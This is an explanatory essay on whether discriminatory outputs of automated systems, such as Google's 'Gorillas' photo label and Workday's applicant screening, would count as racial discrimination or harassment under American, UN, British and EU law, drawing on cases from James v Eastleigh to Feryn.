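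In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against the software company Workday but let his disparate-impact claim go ahead. Mobley, who is Black, said that Workday's screening software had caused him to be rejected for more than 100 jobs. A program has no purpose to uncover, so if courts adopted the June opinion's reading, someone in Mobley's position would have to show that the results probably reflected some person's purpose. But the government's change of legal position in June 2026 did not make such software less racist.

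### "Purpose or effect" in the UN convention

Article 1 of the United Nations' 1965 convention against racial discrimination defines such discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. Because of the word "or", a government can't defend a measure just by showing that it meant no harm. The committee that monitors the convention said in 1993 that it judges effects by looking for an unjustifiable disparate impact on a racial or ethnic group.

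The convention binds states, so Alciné couldn't have used it to sue Google. The United States also ratified it on terms that don't let individuals enforce it directly in American courts. People mostly depend on national laws to enforce it. In October 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that fewer than a quarter of countries had comprehensive anti-discrimination laws and warned that artificial intelligence could deepen systemic racism (allAfrica's *UN Rights Chief Warns AI Bias, Police Discrimination Are Deepening Systemic Racism* (2026)).

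Even if a government had run the photo app, Article 1 would require a distinction based on colour that impaired a right, not just an offensive result. The convention mentions access to services meant for the general public, but the label didn't stop Alciné from using the app. He might argue that he couldn't use it on equal terms if it was liable to insult him, which is reasonable but probably not a strong argument.

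Article 4 deals more directly with how people portray racial groups, since it requires states to punish the spreading of ideas of racial superiority. Intent matters again here, because the committee advises states to consider what a speaker was trying to achieve, among other things, before they treat speech as a crime. This is reasonable, since it would be harsh to punish people for remarks they didn't know were racist. But it makes Article 4 the part of the convention least suited to a label that an automated system produced and nobody chose, even though it is the part closest to representational harm.

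### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

British courts can find direct discrimination, the nearest British equivalent to disparate treatment, even where nobody had a bad motive. In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh. She got in free but he had to pay 75p, because the council gave free entry to anyone of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help people whose incomes had fallen when they retired.

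In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords decided by three to two that a council had directly discriminated by sex when it offered free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay. The majority asked whether he would have got in free if he had been a woman. He would have, so the council's kind motive made no difference. The law on race used the same wording, and British courts have applied the same approach to it.

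A later case shows how far this kind of discrimination can be from racism. JFS, a Jewish school in London, refused to admit a boy because the Orthodox authorities didn't recognise his mother's conversion. In 2009 a bare majority of the Supreme Court held that this was direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. Lord Phillips, the Court's president, said he wasn't calling the policy racist as people generally understand the word. He evidently thought the legal and moral questions could have different answers.

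A British court would ask whether Alciné would have got the label but for his colour. The answer may be yes if the classifier confused people with gorillas because their skin was dark, whatever its makers were thinking, but it may be no if the stage lights at one concert were the cause. The unpublished error rates would therefore matter as much to the court as they do to the philosophers.

But even a bad error rate might not be enough. The pool's rule excluded every man between 60 and 64, while the classifier presumably labelled most dark-skinned people correctly. When a rule doesn't match a protected group so exactly, British courts usually look at the decision-maker's reasons, conscious or unconscious, and a classifier doesn't have any.

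A claimant might do better with indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. He would argue that using the classifier put people of his colour at a particular disadvantage, and Google would have to show that using it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sorting people's pictures is a legitimate aim, but a court could reasonably ask why the labels had to include gorillas before anyone had tested the classifier properly on Black faces.

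### Macpherson and Sewell on institutional racism

Official inquiries can use the word "racism" more freely than courts, because they don't decide who wins a case. In April 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black 18-year-old, at a bus stop in south-east London. The police investigation failed badly, and the government asked a retired judge, William Macpherson, to find out why.

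The Macpherson report of 1999 called the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist, although the inquiry had heard little evidence of open racism by officers. It defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to give people an appropriate and professional service because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. This failure could be found in processes, attitudes and behaviour that disadvantage minorities through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping".

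This definition combines things that philosophers try to distinguish. Even unwitting prejudice and stereotyping are faults in how people think, but an organisation can be ignorant or thoughtless in its procedures when nobody in it is prejudiced. Ture and Hamilton's earlier definition required a racist purpose.

Macpherson's definition fits the complaint about Google's testing quite well. If the former employees were right, Google gave Black users a worse service because hardly anybody had thought about them. But the definition applies to organisations, so we can't use it to decide whether the label was racist.

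The report also recommended that the police treat as racist any incident that the victim or any other person perceives as racist. By that standard, the folder was a racist incident as soon as somebody saw it as racist. The recommendation's purpose was to make officers record and investigate complaints instead of dismissing them at the start. An investigation might still conclude that race had nothing to do with the incident, so this is a rule about when to investigate and shouldn't be used as a definition of racism.

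In 2021 a government commission led by Tony Sewell argued that people were using "institutional racism" too loosely. It accepted Macpherson's definition but wanted to reserve the term for proven, deep-seated racism at the level of a whole system. One label in one man's account would clearly not meet that standard, though internal records of how Google chose its pictures and testers might. The commission also called for guidance on how equality law applies to decisions made with algorithms.

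Much of this dispute is about what happens when an official body uses the word "racist". In 2023 a review by Louise Casey again found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, accepted her findings but refused to use the term, which he called ambiguous and politicised. They agreed about most of the facts, and a legal definition wouldn't have resolved their remaining disagreement.

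### European law and algorithms

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 also prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, and neither kind requires hostility. The most useful comparison for the photo label is a case about electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The power company CHEZ placed meters six or seven metres up in a district where most people were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said it was trying to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma herself, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

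In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice said that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and indirect discrimination even without such reasons. Besides the difficulty of reading a meter, the judges described the practice as offensive and stigmatising, because it marked a whole district as thieves. So stigma can count in European law, at least when it comes with a practical disadvantage. Alciné suffered the stigma without such a disadvantage, and it is less certain that this would be enough.

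In 2018 a Finnish tribunal also found direct discrimination in an automated decision. A credit company had refused a man a loan for building materials. Its scoring system used statistics about groups, including sex, age and native language, and he would have scored better as a woman or as a Swedish speaker. The tribunal held that this was unlawful, although the system could work this way without anyone disliking Finnish-speaking men. But someone had chosen those characteristics as inputs, whereas nobody has shown that Google's classifier had a category for race.

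The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers before anyone suffers harm. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers, must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not they intend to discriminate. The list of high-risk uses again centers on goods that people can be denied, such as jobs and loans, and doesn't include sorting holiday pictures.

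### Insults and degrading portrayals

Harassment law is the closest fit for the "Gorillas" folder. Under Britain's Equality Act of 2010, harassment includes unwanted conduct related to race that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a degrading environment for them. The Act covers services to the public, free or paid, and courts can award money for injured feelings. They must consider how the person perceived the conduct and whether it was reasonable for it to have that effect. A man who took offence at "Seals" would probably fail the reasonableness test, but the history of comparing Black people to apes makes it easy to see why a Black man's reaction to "Gorillas" was reasonable.

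The main obstacle is the word "conduct". Google offered the service and chose its labels, but no employee put this label on this picture, and it isn't clear whether a court would treat the program's output as Google's conduct. If a shop installed a talking till that insulted Black customers, most people would hold the shop responsible, certainly once the staff knew. The EU's definition is harder to meet, because the conduct must both violate someone's dignity and create a hostile or degrading environment. A folder that lasted about a day might not create such an environment.

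American courts have also recognised the force of the comparison, mainly in employment cases. In a 2001 case about a supervisor who regularly called Black employees "monkeys", a federal appeals court said that likening a person's appearance to a jungle beast was degrading and humiliating in the extreme. A word's history can also be evidence of motive. In a 2006 case about a manager who had called Black workers "boy", the Supreme Court held that the word might show racial hostility even without a racial adjective, depending on factors such as tone, local custom and historical usage.

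In these cases, the history therefore helps show both what the manager was thinking and how badly a remark degrades someone. Only the second use applies to a classifier, because it doesn't depend on the speaker. If a firm used a photo app for its staff directory and left a Black employee labelled as a gorilla after he had complained, a court could use the history in both ways. The label would be just as degrading on the first day, but he would be much more likely to get a remedy under American law after the firm had ignored his complaint.

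Harassment law still requires a particular victim, whereas Katzman and colleagues hold that a demeaning label harms a whole group. European law has dealt with a similar problem in hiring. A director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors, said publicly that it wouldn't employ immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, so the public body that later became Unia brought the case. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the statement alone was direct discrimination, because it would discourage people from applying. The firm had portrayed a group as unwelcome, but the Court could act because jobs were at stake. A Black person who only heard about Google's folder would have no comparable claim in any of these systems, even if Katzman and colleagues are right that it harmed him.
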